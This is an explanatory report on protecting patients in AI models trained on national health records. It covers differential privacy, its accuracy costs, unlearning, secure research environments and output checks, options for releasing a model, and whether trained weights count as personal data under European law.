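Epsilon (ε) limits how far the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, one can be at most e (about 2.7) times the other. Delta (δ) allows for rare results that break this limit. It should be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. Otherwise, a process that published one randomly chosen person's whole file could meet the definition, even with ε at zero.

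*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, by a privacy researcher who blogs as Ted, illustrates differential privacy with a survey about illegal drugs. Each person flips a coin in secret. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user says yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time, a ratio of three, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. One person's yes proves little. But if 400 out of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those answers are random. That leaves about 150 yeses among about 500 truthful answers, so about 30% of people use drugs. Differentially private training also adds randomness that hides each person's data but averages out over many people.

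Epsilon also limits how much an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that Maria's record is in the data. Leaving δ aside, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, they can rise to 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 2.7/3.7, or 73%. At ε = 8, they can rise to 2,981 to 1, or 99.97%.

| ε | The attacker's odds can grow by | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
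|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 45% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 94% | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) proves that a similar interpretation holds when δ is not zero. The caps apply even to an attacker who knows every other record in the data, which is far more than real attackers know. But at ε = 8 the caps rule out almost nothing, so the protection depends on real attacks being much weaker than the worst case.

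Differential privacy also limits attribute inference, the main danger when everyone's record is in the data. Some versions of the definition count a changed record as one removal and one addition, which doubles the privacy-loss bound ε for that change. No version limits what a model can predict about a person from other people's records.

### How private training works

In ordinary training, each record produces a gradient, a list of the small changes to the weights that would improve the model's prediction for that record. DP-SGD, the usual private training method, handles these gradients differently.

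1. **Clip.** The software calculates each record's gradient separately and shrinks any that is longer than a fixed limit. If the limit is 1 and Maria's gradient for two weights is (3, 4), its length is 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). An unusual patient can no longer pull the model harder than the limit allows.
2. **Add noise.** The software adds up the clipped gradients for a random batch of records, adds a random number to each weight's total, and divides by the size of the batch.
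3. **Track the loss.** Each step reveals a little more about the records, so the software keeps a running total of ε and stops training when the total reaches the agreed budget.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 patients, the clipping limit is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Maria can change the total update to any weight by at most 1, about the size of the noise. If all 1,000 patients push a weight by 0.1 in the same direction, the total is 100, far above the noise. The model can learn what the patients have in common while Maria's own contribution stays hidden.

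Privacy losses add up across training steps. Ted shows that publishing the results of two processes, each with the same ε, gives a combined limit of 2ε. Adding ε this way over thousands of steps would give an extremely high limit. Modern accounting methods give a much lower one, partly because an attacker doesn't know which random batches included Maria's data. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with a billion weights that was trained for 100,000 steps with a final ε of 2.

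Private training needs very large batches. VaultGemma's contained about 518,000 pieces of text on average, whereas Delphi-2M's contained 128 histories. If the same noise were added to both, the average over 128 histories would be about 4,000 times noisier. National data has an advantage here because it can fill such large batches. In a batch of 500,000 people, about 50 have a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and their combined effect on the weights can stand out from the noise even though no individual's does.

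The limit that differential privacy places on leakage holds whatever anyone later does with the weights, including asking the model any number of questions or training it further. That makes the method attractive to a state that might release a model. But nobody can verify differential privacy by inspecting the weights, because, as *Lowering the cost of anonymization* explains, it is a property of the process that produced them. A state would need to run the training itself or examine the developer's code and logs.

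### Counting people instead of records

The definition protects whatever the developer counts as one record, and developers often choose a unit smaller than a person. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which describes private training for a medical chatbot, protects each training example by default and treats protection for each patient as an extension for deployments that require it.

Suppose Maria has five hospital records in the data and the developer protects each at ε = 1. Removing one record can multiply the probability of a result by up to e, so removing all five can multiply it by up to e⁵, or about 148. Her limit is therefore ε = 5, and an attacker who starts at even odds could reach 99.3% certainty instead of 73%. The allowance δ also grows, by a factor of about 86. Advertising ε = 1 would be badly misleading about Maria's protection because that figure applies only to each record separately.

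Knolle and colleagues tested this in their *Nature* audit by training 200 models at each of several levels of protection, on heart tracings and on mammograms, and attacking them as they had attacked the ordinary models. Stronger protection lowered the risk for every patient. At ε = 1, however, the attack did better on some patients than the limit for a single record allows. This is consistent with the limit, which applied to each record, because many patients had several records. The mammogram dataset has 18 or 19 images per woman on average, so a limit of ε = 1 per image gives a typical woman a limit of about 18, which is no real protection.

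The audit is less helpful on how much accuracy private training loses. Knolle and colleagues plotted the private models' accuracy but did not quantify the loss, and they tuned the models only for a very loose privacy budget of ε = 100, so better tuning would probably have reduced it. Their optimism that strong privacy can come with little loss of accuracy is based on other people's studies.

The same group compared the two ways of counting more directly in a later study. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, describe a harm that can occur without an attacker. If a state trains a model on Maria's healthy heart tracings and her hospital uses it years later, when she is having a heart attack, the model may partly recognise her and be biased towards classifying her new tracing as healthy.

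To test for this, the researchers repeated the audit's 200-model design on patients' older records and compared predictions for the same patients' later records. Most changes were small, but some exceeded 70 percentage points, and a few appeared on tracings made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. Models trained on a patient's earlier data were more likely to miss a condition new to that patient. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and the researchers simulated the clinical decisions, so no one knows how many patients this harms. The risk is especially relevant to a state, which would use its model on the people whose records trained it.

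Protecting each patient almost eliminated the effect, although protecting each record at ε = 1 did not. In one dataset of heart tracings, no later record showed a significant change at an ε of 1, 10 or 100, and only two did at 1,000. An ε of 1,000 gives no useful guarantee, so the benefit at that level must come from clipping and noise protecting patients better in practice than can be proven. Part of the benefit may also come from Knolle and colleagues keeping only each patient's latest tracing, a crude method that made the models less accurate than a better one would have.

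In a model like Delphi-2M, each person's history is already a single sequence, so protecting whole sequences protects each person, unless the developer cuts long histories into pieces or the registers hold the same person twice. Knolle and colleagues add that relatives can weaken the protection, since a sister's record may reveal some of what Maria's would.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

The most detailed recent evidence comes from chest X-rays. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise five findings, using 591,884 X-rays from five datasets. They varied the privacy budget and the starting weights. The table gives each model's average AUC over the five datasets and its AUC for the age or sex group on which it did worst.

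| Starting weights | No privacy | ε of at most 1 | Worst group, ε of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.498 |
| Trained on labelled everyday photographs | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| Trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled web images | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| Trained privately on other chest X-rays | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.697 |
| Trained on other chest X-rays, without privacy | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.782 |

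Under strict privacy, a model that started from random weights learned almost nothing, while the performance of one already trained to read chest X-rays fell by about 0.05. Loosening the second model's privacy budget from 1 to 9 recovered only about 0.01 of that loss, so a developer with good starting weights gains little by choosing a weak privacy guarantee.

The best starting weights came from training on 153,255 X-rays of other patients, and the later private training did not protect those patients. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained the starting weights privately too, at an ε of about 8, accuracy fell by another 0.05 under the strict privacy budget. A state could avoid this problem with enough suitable public data, but no public collection of life histories is as large as the public collections of photographs.

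Training fewer weights reduces the performance loss, because the software adds noise to each weight it trains. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. On the two datasets they used for this test, LoRA roughly halved the loss at the strict privacy budget, to 0.018 and 0.025.

Even these losses are large compared with the gains from some complex models. The Austrian hospital model improved on a simple method by a median of 0.006 in AUC, less than an eighth of the 0.05 loss above. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a state should also test a simple model under the same privacy budget. A simple model with few weights might lose so little that it outperforms the private complex one. The privacy limit in the X-ray study also applied to each image, and protecting each patient would reduce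 performance further.

Language models lose more performance. VaultGemma scored 11% on a test of general knowledge, against 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. Its developers judged its general ability to be similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. However, they found no memorisation when they prompted it with the openings of about a million training passages, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they checked had memorised some. The limit of ε = 2 applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens, and a document could appear up to seven times in the training data. The limit for such a document could therefore be as high as 14, by the same multiplication as for Maria's five records.

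Language models trained with differential privacy also make more things up. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained an older model further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles, and checked the claims against the originals. On AI topics too recent to be in the model's original training data, 37.7% of claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before this training, so at ε = 8 it seems to have learned no new facts about these topics.

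Ramesh and colleagues also found that a private model learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the data, and under the stricter privacy budgets it did not learn even repeated facts. These models tended to write something false in place of a missing fact rather than leave it out. The usual measure of how well a model predicts text did not reveal the problem, since private models often did better on it while getting more facts wrong. A health service that wanted a private model to write discharge summaries would have to check the facts directly.

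None of these studies trained a model of coded life histories, so it is hard to say how private training would affect Delphi-2M or Foresight. Delphi-2M's training set of more than 400,000 histories would probably be too small to meet a strict privacy budget without losing accuracy. Foresight's 57 million people might be enough, but the computing needed for very large batches would be expensive.

### Who loses the accuracy

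Differentially private training tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups, such as patients with rare diseases. Their unusual records often produce larger gradients, so clipping removes more of what the model could learn from them. Because there are few of these patients, their combined effect is also less likely to rise above the added noise.

In Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' X-ray study, patients aged 70 and over usually got the least accurate results. With the best starting weights, strict privacy lowered the AUC by 0.059 for the worst-scoring age group, compared with 0.051 on average, and widened the gap between the best and worst age groups from 0.039 to 0.044. With starting weights from everyday photographs, the gap narrowed slightly, but only because accuracy fell sharply for everyone.

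These differences are small, but Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared patients by age and sex, not by ethnicity, and looked at five findings common enough to appear in every dataset. A government would need to publish the private model's accuracy for each group it claims to serve, because average accuracy could be high even if the model no longer works for patients with a rare condition.

### Choosing epsilon

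There is no agreed safe value of ε. A review of 74 studies, which Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues summarise, found that private medical models stayed clinically useful at an ε near 10 and commonly lost accuracy near 1. But at ε = 10, an attacker who starts at even odds could in theory become 99.995% certain that a particular record was in the training data. A developer who picks that value is relying on the practical protection from noise and clipping, which can be considerable, rather than on the mathematical limit.

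Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, propose that an agency first decide how much risk it will accept and then calculate ε from that. Suppose officials decide that an attacker who is 10% sure of a sensitive fact about someone should never become more than 25% sure. The odds may then rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, a factor of three, so ε can be at most about 1.1, the same value as in the drug survey. This approach is better because ministers and patients can debate a 25% limit more easily than a value of ε.

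Officials also have to plan for the privacy loss from later versions. If a state retrained its model every year and released each version at ε = 1, the limit on total privacy loss could be as high as 10 after ten years. Careful accounting would give a lower limit, but still well above 1.

The United States has already used differential privacy on a whole population, to protect the statistics published from its 2020 census. Protecting published statistics is easier than protecting a model with millions of weights. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains the versions of the definition most relevant to the census system. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a lack of standards makes differential privacy hard to use well, and gives the example of a software vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible. *Guidelines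 for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) contains the agency's advice on judging such promises.

Strong protection is possible for small models. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) describes a private classifier for tabular data. On maternal health records under two strict privacy settings, a membership attack had an average AUC of about 0.50, and the AUCs for the most exposed 5% of records started at only about 0.51.

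Hospitals have been slow to adopt the method, Moritz Knolle told Physics World in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. One reason may be that they see the lower score immediately but never see the leaks the method prevents. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) write in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that researchers still have a poor idea of how common or severe leaks from these models are, which makes it difficult to say how much accuracy is worth giving up.

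### Federated learning

In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) tested federated learning on models that predict a patient's next event, using 122,251 intensive care stays at three American health systems. After each round of training, a central server averaged the three systems' model weights. If each system counts in proportion to its number of patients, the largest accounts for 54% of the average and the smallest for 18%.

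The shared model came close to a model trained on all the records in one place, and most of the improvement came within five to ten rounds. But pooling the records raised the average AUC only from 0.810, for models that each system trained alone, to 0.816. The shared model was most useful to hospitals with little data, and locally trained models caught up after about 3,000 patients. So the VITAL platform might help a small Canadian province a good deal and Ontario rather less.

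Federated learning avoids making another copy of the records, which matters after the leaks from UK Biobank. The finished model is still open to attack. The model updates sent during training can also leak information, so a careful coordinator would use encryption that reveals only their combined total.

Developers can add differential privacy to federated training. *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that the added noise had only a marginal effect on a federated model for heart disease, because the method for combining the hospitals' updates smoothed it out. Before relying on such a result, a state should check whether the privacy limit, ε, applies to a single record, a patient or a whole hospital's contribution, because the same value means something different in each case.

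### Synthetic records

Synthetic records are artificial records that a model generates. Researchers can study them without seeing real patients' files, and developers can train a second model on them, as Shmatko and colleagues did with histories from Delphi-2M. But if the first model has memorised a patient's history, it may reproduce that history as a synthetic record.

Developers test for leakage, but inconsistently. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, compared the privacy tests behind four well-known generators of patient histories. Each generator was tested with a different membership inference attack. One test ignored the order of events, although order helps make a history recognisable. Another labelled the half of the patients closest to the generated records as members of the training set, however far away they were. All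 four reported only averages, and the tests differed too much to tell which generator was safest.

Many privacy tests measure only how closely synthetic records resemble real ones. Resemblance is a poor guide to leakage, because two healthy people can have nearly identical records without any copying, and a synthetic record can differ from a real patient's in most places and still reveal her rare diagnosis. Stibbe and colleagues want developers to audit the generator itself, patient by patient, with the planted secrets and reconstruction tests that researchers use on language models. They have not yet determined what score should stop a release.

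Training the generator with differential privacy would give stronger protection, because the same limit on leakage would apply to everything it produced. But the synthetic records would also inherit the private model's weaknesses, including its inaccuracy on rare diseases.

Another option is to train on artificial data from a generator that never saw the state's records. Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, used Google's image generator Nano Banana to make artificial scans, trained models on those alone, and tested them on real patients' scans. For pneumonia, a model trained on artificial X-rays had an AUC of 0.877 on one dataset, against 0.908 for a model trained on the same number of real ones. For kidney stones, the figures were 0.711 and 0.749. Neither gap was statistically significant, but the model trained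 on artificial images scored slightly lower in both cases.

The models trained on artificial images often overestimated patients' risk. One model for detecting a detached retina had an AUC of 0.963 on a public dataset but 0.663 on a private one. Peng and colleagues warn that the generator may have been trained on public medical images, which could make the public test too easy. This approach could let a state train models for common conditions without using its patients' scans. It seems much less promising for life histories, because a general-purpose generator has presumably been trained on few of them.

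### Cheaper precautions

Developers can also reduce memorisation with ordinary good practice, such as removing duplicate records, stopping training before the model overfits, and making no more passes through the data than they need. When Askari and Golnari trained their X-ray classifier for longer, it leaked more but was no more accurate.

None of this guarantees protection against leakage. In the *Nature* audit, Knolle and colleagues kept only the version of each model that did best on new patients, which is a form of early stopping, and some patients were still almost perfectly identifiable. In national registers, the most useful check is probably that each person appears only once, since a second entry under another ID number doubles their exposure and weakens any per-person limit.

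The choice of model also affects leakage. In their study of returning patients, Knolle and colleagues compared three kinds of model on the same emergency department records. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, having a patient's earlier records in the training data significantly changed the predictions for 2.25% of later records. The figure was 0.12% for a neural network and 0.04% for logistic regression. Hospitals often use random forests because they are simple and work well on tables of data, and few people would think of them as a privacy risk. Replacing one with logistic regression may reduce accuracy somewhat, but a state can measure the loss in an afternoon.

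### Removing a person after training

People may opt out after a model has been trained on their records, and they have some legal rights to have data erased. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a particular person's record.

The surest way to remove a person's record from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain from scratch. That would be far too expensive for a very large language model, but the models states are building are small. Foresight takes four days to train, so retraining it every three months without the people who had recently opted out would take about 16 days of computing a year. A developer can reduce the computing further by splitting the population into, say, ten groups, training a model on each and averaging their predictions. When someone opts out, only their group's model needs retraining.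 However, each model learns from only a tenth of the people, which harms predictions most for rare diseases.

Quicker methods adjust the existing weights to undo one person's influence, but showing that they worked is hard. A tester can train many models without Maria's record, train many more with it, apply the unlearning method to the second set, and then query both sets about her. If an attacker can't tell the two sets apart, the method has probably worked for her. This test adds the unlearning step to the design of the *Nature* audit. Because it requires training many models, it is practical for Delphi-2M but hardly for Foresight.

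A good result shows only that the attacks the tester tried failed. It is weak evidence about other patients, because a method that works on average may fail for the few people whose records the model memorised most strongly. The tester also needs Maria's record to run the test, so someone has to keep the file she wanted deleted. An outsider who has only the weights can't verify unlearning at all, because they have nothing to compare the weights with. At present, a state can confirm from its own logs that it retrained a model without someone's record, but it can't offer comparable proof that a quicker method removed every trace.

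Unlearning can create a new leak. Someone who has the model from before and after Maria opted out can compare the two, and the differences may reveal information about her record. Patient-level differential privacy at a low ε avoids much of this risk because it limits her record's influence on the model. Without it, a state that wants to honour later refusals has to control every copy of the weights, since retraining doesn't change copies that developers have already downloaded.

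## Can data stay in a secure environment, and can the trained model leave it?

Records can stay in a secure research environment if staff check everything researchers take out. It is harder to let a trained model leave. Tests can detect leaks of the training data but cannot rule them out, so the risk of releasing a model depends largely on who will hold the weights.

### From application to export

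Most secure environments in Britain follow the Five Safes, a framework for checking whether the people, project, setting, data and outputs are safe. For example, a university team might want to use NHS England's environment to predict heart attacks in women who had diabetes in pregnancy.

The team first applies to the Data Access Request Service. According to the *Transparency Notice*, NHS England staff vet the applicants and their purpose and check that the request is lawful. The university then signs a data sharing agreement, and each researcher accepts a further agreement with NHS England on using the environment. The researcher's obligations are also part of the university's contract, so one person's misconduct can put the university in breach. Regional environments have their own forms, and OneLondon's *London SDE Data Access Request Form Template* (2026) includes a tick box for "AI/algorithm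 development".

NHS England's *Secure data environment service* describes pseudonymised records, limited to what each project needs, which the team analyses in a remote workspace. According to NHS England's *Secure data environments*, the provider controls who can log in, which data they see, what they can do with the data and which findings they can take out. NHS England's *Safe outputs* forbids screenshots, screen sharing and copying figures out by hand, and researchers who break these rules can lose access. Nothing stops a researcher from photographing the screen, so this part of the system relies on trust.

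Before publishing, the team submits its results for output checking. UK Biobank's platform lacked this step when people exported volunteers' records, and the Foresight team had not yet requested a check when NHS England paused the project.

### How staff check a table

NHS England's *Output your results* requires researchers to hide every count under 10 and round larger ones to the nearest 5. This would apply, for example, to a count of women in one district who had a heart attack after diabetes in pregnancy.

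| Age | True count | Released count |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 7 | * |
| 60 and over | 36 | 35 |
| All ages | 43 | 45 |

Small counts are risky because someone who knows that Maria is one of the seven people in a group could learn whatever else the researchers publish about that group. Hiding only the 7 would not protect her, since anyone could subtract the 36 people in the older group from the total of 43. If the total is also rounded to 45 and the older group to 35, the total could be anything from 43 to 47 and the older group anything from 33 to 37. The hidden count must then be at least 6, and the star that replaces it means it is below 10, so a reader cannot tell whether it is 6, 7, 8 or 9.

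The rules for hiding small counts and rounding the rest have to fit together. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* explains that the service used to hide counts of 5 or fewer and round the rest to the nearest 5. A published 5 could therefore only mean 6 or 7, so OpenSAFELY now hides counts of 7 or fewer. The document also warns about counts of zero or 100%. For example, if every premature baby born to mothers of a certain age tested positive for cannabis, the table would reveal something about each of those mothers.

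Researchers must also describe each file and give the checkers the underlying numbers. NHS England staff review each request within three working days. They check code as well as tables, because a programmer might leave a comment such as "3 people" beside a search for people of one age, ethnicity and neighbourhood.

### Why the same check fails for weights

A checker can find the risky cell in a table because each cell describes a known group of people. No single weight in a neural network describes a group, and any one patient's influence is spread across many weights. Reading all 2.2 million weights of Delphi-2M would therefore tell a checker nothing about a particular patient. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) warns that a checker's failure to see anything disclosive in a model does not remotely suggest that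 the model is safe.

Preen and Smith report that output checkers in secure environments typically require a regression to use at least ten more records than it has adjustable numbers. Delphi-2M and Foresight would both fail this test if each person counted as one record, because they have more weights than people in their training data. Foresight would pass easily if each of its billions of medical events counted as a record, but counting people makes more sense because the rule is meant to protect them. Failing doesn't prove that a model leaks personal data, but it means the model falls outside the conditions in which checkers have learned to trust coefficients.

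A dishonest researcher could also hide records in the weights. Developers commonly store each weight as 32 binary digits, and changing the last eight barely affects the predictions. In Delphi-2M, those digits could hold more than 600,000 diagnoses, each with the patient's age in days. Rounding the weights before release would destroy records hidden this way, but a careful attacker could hide them elsewhere.

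A trained model has no obvious route out of NHS England's national secure environment. The file types permitted for export include no standard format for model weights, although a text file could hold the weights as a list of numbers. NHS England has dropped a limit of 1,000 rows or 30 columns, which would have blocked a file of several million numbers. But the remaining rules allow only aggregated results suitable for the public domain, and a checker would presumably refuse a large file of unexplained numbers.

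### Testing a model before release

GRAIMATTER, a British project that finished in 2022, made the fullest recommendations on releasing models. Its researchers interviewed staff at 20 secure environments in Britain and abroad and found that none had a mature process for checking models. The project recommends that, before training starts, staff set aside some records that the developers never see and the data's legal controller decide how much leakage would block a release.

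When the developers ask to export the model, staff check the file's type and make sure the file is much smaller than the training data. They read the training code for signs of hidden records and run the model on the data they set aside, to confirm that it behaves as the developers described. Then they attack the model by comparing its answers about people in the training data with its answers about people outside it. GRAIMATTER advises against judging these attacks by their average success alone, which fits the later findings of the *Nature* audit.

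Some models can disclose training records without being attacked. A nearest-neighbour model predicts a patient's outcome by looking up the most similar patients in its training data, so it has to store those records. GRAIMATTER recommends differential privacy or similar protection for such models, and for neural networks large enough to memorise their training data. The project did not cover medical images, models pretrained on data from elsewhere, or comparisons between several released models. These are large gaps, since hospitals often adapt an existing model and a state may release a new version every year.

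*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, free software that implements much of this advice. One part, SafeModel, warns researchers during training about settings that encourage memorisation, using limits chosen by the environment's staff. It also detects when someone has changed the settings without retraining. The other part runs attacks on the finished model and writes a report for the output checkers.

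The attribute inference test takes a record with one fact missing and tries every possible value for it. It guesses only if one value, or one continuous range, makes the model most confident and that confidence passes a threshold. Suppose it correctly fills in smoking status for 12% of the patients in the training data and 10% of other patients. The ratio is 1.2, and anything above 1 counts as leakage. Counting only the excess over the rate for other patients separates memorisation from ordinary prediction.

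SACRO-ML also includes a membership attack that learns from the model's answers about the real training and test records, an advantage no outsider would have. It aims to estimate the worst an attacker could do because, as Smith and colleagues point out, staff cannot control which new attacks people use after release. The estimate could still be too low, since the attack uses only the model's answers and someone holding the weights might find a better method. But the attack needs no extra copies of the model, so NHS England could run it on Foresight with far less computing than a full audit would need.

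### Cheap checks first

The likelihood-ratio attack is the standard test, but it requires many reference models. Preen and Smith looked for ways to reject risky models with less computation, using decision trees and two methods that combine many trees.

Their first stage is to check a model's settings for risk before training. A decision tree sorts patients into smaller and smaller groups, and it is usually high-risk if it can go deeper than seven levels and end with groups of seven or fewer. They derived such rules from 1,776 intensive care patients and tested them on five other datasets. The rules identified the riskiest fifth of settings with an average accuracy of 91% to 95%, depending on the kind of model, though calling every setting safe would be right 80% of the time. Avoiding the flagged settings had little effect on performance. For random forests on one dataset, the best achievable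 AUC fell by 0.005, while the attack's AUC fell by 0.13.

The second stage examines the trained model for the problems checkers look for in tables, such as too few records per parameter, very small groups and complete confidence in a prediction. Almost every model that these checks flagged was also vulnerable to the likelihood-ratio attack, but so were many that they did not flag. Only models that pass both stages go on to that attack, which takes a lot of computation.

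A check that takes little compute can justify refusing to release a model but not releasing one, as Preen and Smith stress. Their datasets were also small, so the rules may not apply to a model of life histories.

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| File size, file type and training code | That the file is not simply a copy of the data | That the weights hold no hidden or memorised records |
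| Rules about settings | That a tree model's settings are among the riskiest | That other settings are safe |
| Structural checks | That a tree model is very probably vulnerable | That an unflagged model is safe |
| Simulated attacks | That the model leaks to those attacks | That it resists others, or protects people the staff did not test |
| Differentially private training | A mathematical limit on what one record can reveal | That the limit is strict enough, or that small groups are safe |

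Even if the attacks find no one exposed, many people could be. Suppose staff test 10,000 people chosen at random from Foresight's training data and find none exposed. If three in every 10,000 people were exposed, there would still be a 5% chance of that result, so staff could not confidently rule out about 17,000 exposed people among 57 million. They would do better to concentrate on patients with unusual histories, though they would have to guess in advance what makes someone easy to identify.

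### What environments and governments do now

Some environments already check trained models before letting them out. The Eastern England SDE (2026), a regional NHS environment, published its procedure in March. Researchers document the model's purpose and training, and checkers use SACRO-ML's results to decide whether to release it, send it back for changes or refuse it. Under HIC Services' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, staff at an environment in Dundee ask for documented training code and may run membership attacks themselves. UK LLC lets researchers study data from many long-running British cohorts. In December 2025, its policy allowed them to ask to bring AI models in but not to take any out.

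This patchwork is partly due to a shortage of skills. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes checking models as "very much a specialist activity". GRAIMATTER proposed a shared team of experts to work across environments, which would be cheaper than training a team in each one. Its members have since presented a framework called RELEASE-AI, listed among their 2025 work in *GRAIMATTER guidelines and resources for AI model access*.

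Governments have set few common rules. England's Department of Health and Social Care committed in 2022 to making secure environments the default for NHS data, according to *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data*. UK Biobank reported in June 2026 that the department was "soon due" to publish guidelines for these environments, which UK Biobank's own platform will have to meet. The guidance the department issued in July concerns access to genomic data.

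*Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) sets out how EU national authorities should build secure environments for the European Health Data Space. TEHDAS2, the European project behind the document, describes it as non-binding. The document separates the minimum requirements for a single environment from a later system in which several could compute together. No government appears to have adopted a binding test that a trained model must pass before it leaves a secure environment.

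PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* argues that Britain's Health Data Research Service needs a credible strategy for auditing models and limiting memorisation, and that it isn't enough to say the analysis takes place in a secure setting. This is right because a secure setting protects the records only until someone approves an export.

### Four options for a finished model

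| Option | Attacks that remain | Who can monitor them | Can the state undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model inside | Misuse by approved users; leaks through exported results | The environment's staff | Yes, by deleting the model |
| Allow queries only | Membership and attribute inference from its answers; extraction, if it generates text or histories | Whoever hosts the model | It can end access but cannot recall answers |
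| Release it to vetted holders | All of these, plus attacks that use the weights | The holders, and the state only through audits | Only if every holder deletes every copy |
| Publish the weights | All of these, by anyone | Nobody | No |

Query access can let a state use a more accurate model than it would be willing to publish. GRAIMATTER suggests that the secure environment's operators, the researchers or a trusted third party could run the model on a secure server, with outside testers checking the query limits. Hospitals could also install software containing the model, but hackers could then get around the limits more easily.

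Capping the number of queries does little to protect one person, because attribute inference about Maria's psychiatric admission would take only two queries, one with the admission in her history and one without. A better control, which GRAIMATTER also mentions, is to accept only real patients' data. If the hospital's system sends Maria's actual record and nobody can edit it first, the attacker can't compare the two versions. Most people able to make the query could already read her file.

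Releasing the model to vetted holders brings back the problems of sending out data. A contract can forbid attacks and limit the model to a stated purpose, but the state can't watch what happens on the holder's computers. Delphi-2M's weights take up about nine megabytes when stored in the usual way, small enough to email, and UK Biobank has had trouble confirming that institutions deleted much larger files. Release to another secure environment is safer, because staff there can log what users do with the model.

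Publishing the weights suits models that would reveal little about patients even to a determined attacker, such as one trained under a strict limit on how much each patient's data can influence it. With any other model, the state would be relying on no one inventing a successful attack later.

### Should only findings leave?

The group medConfidential proposes that only findings should leave the secure environment, so no one would have to decide who may hold the model's weights. It argues that doctors can compare a published finding with other evidence and challenge it, which they cannot do with a file of weights. To work out what the model has found, the group suggests principal component analysis, which condenses many related measurements into a few. But this technique summarises patterns in data and would seldom explain why a model rates one patient above another.

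The larger problem is that a model confined to the secure environment cannot be used to warn a patient about a risk to her heart. Smith and colleagues also object that other researchers cannot reproduce results from a model they cannot take out. Delphi-2M, for example, could be tested on Danish data only because its weights could be moved.

Meeting either objection does not require publishing the model. The Danish test would have worked just as well if the weights had moved from one secure environment to another. For patient care, a hospital could send Maria's history to a hosted model and receive a risk estimate. The host would then be part of the health service, handling live records of named patients at all hours, which research environments were not built to do.

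Researchers can often avoid the expense of hosting the full model by using it inside the environment only to learn which facts matter most, then exporting a formula with perhaps twenty coefficients that staff can check by ordinary means. Patients would often lose little, judging by the Austrian hospital study, where the sequence model's median advantage was tiny. Hosting the full model is worth the expense for predictions where its advantage is large enough to change someone's treatment.

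## When is a trained model itself personal data, and what must the law require?

Under European law, a trained model contains personal data if people could use it to learn about an identifiable person in the training data, by means they are reasonably likely to have. Regulators have to judge each model separately. None appears to have published a decision on a model trained on a whole population's records.

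Suppose Denmark trained a model like Delphi-2M and let a company take a copy of the weights. If the weights contained personal data, the GDPR would apply to the company as well as the state. The company would need a legal basis for keeping its copy, and would have to secure it, use it only for stated purposes, and respond if Maria asked to see or erase her data. If the weights were anonymous, the GDPR would impose none of these duties, and the company could sell or publish the model unless a contract or another law forbade it.

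### The European regulators' test

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data. The board answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It reasoned that details of the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that information can be about a person even in a form only a machine can read.

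A model can never count as anonymous if its purpose is to reproduce information about the people it learned from. The board's example is a model that imitates one person's voice. Any other model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data directly from the weights or obtain it, deliberately or by accident, by querying the model. The likelihood of each must be "insignificant for any data subject", which means for every person in the training data.

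Whether a trained model is personal data depends on who might try to extract personal data from it and what resources they have. Regulators should consider the time and money an attack would take, the technology available, and what else the attacker might know. They should also consider people who were never supposed to have access to the model. The EDPB accepts that a model only employees can reach may need less testing than one anyone can download, which favours keeping a model in a secure research environment. But filtering a model's answers is not enough on its own to show that the model isn't personal data, because regulators must also consider direct access to the weights.

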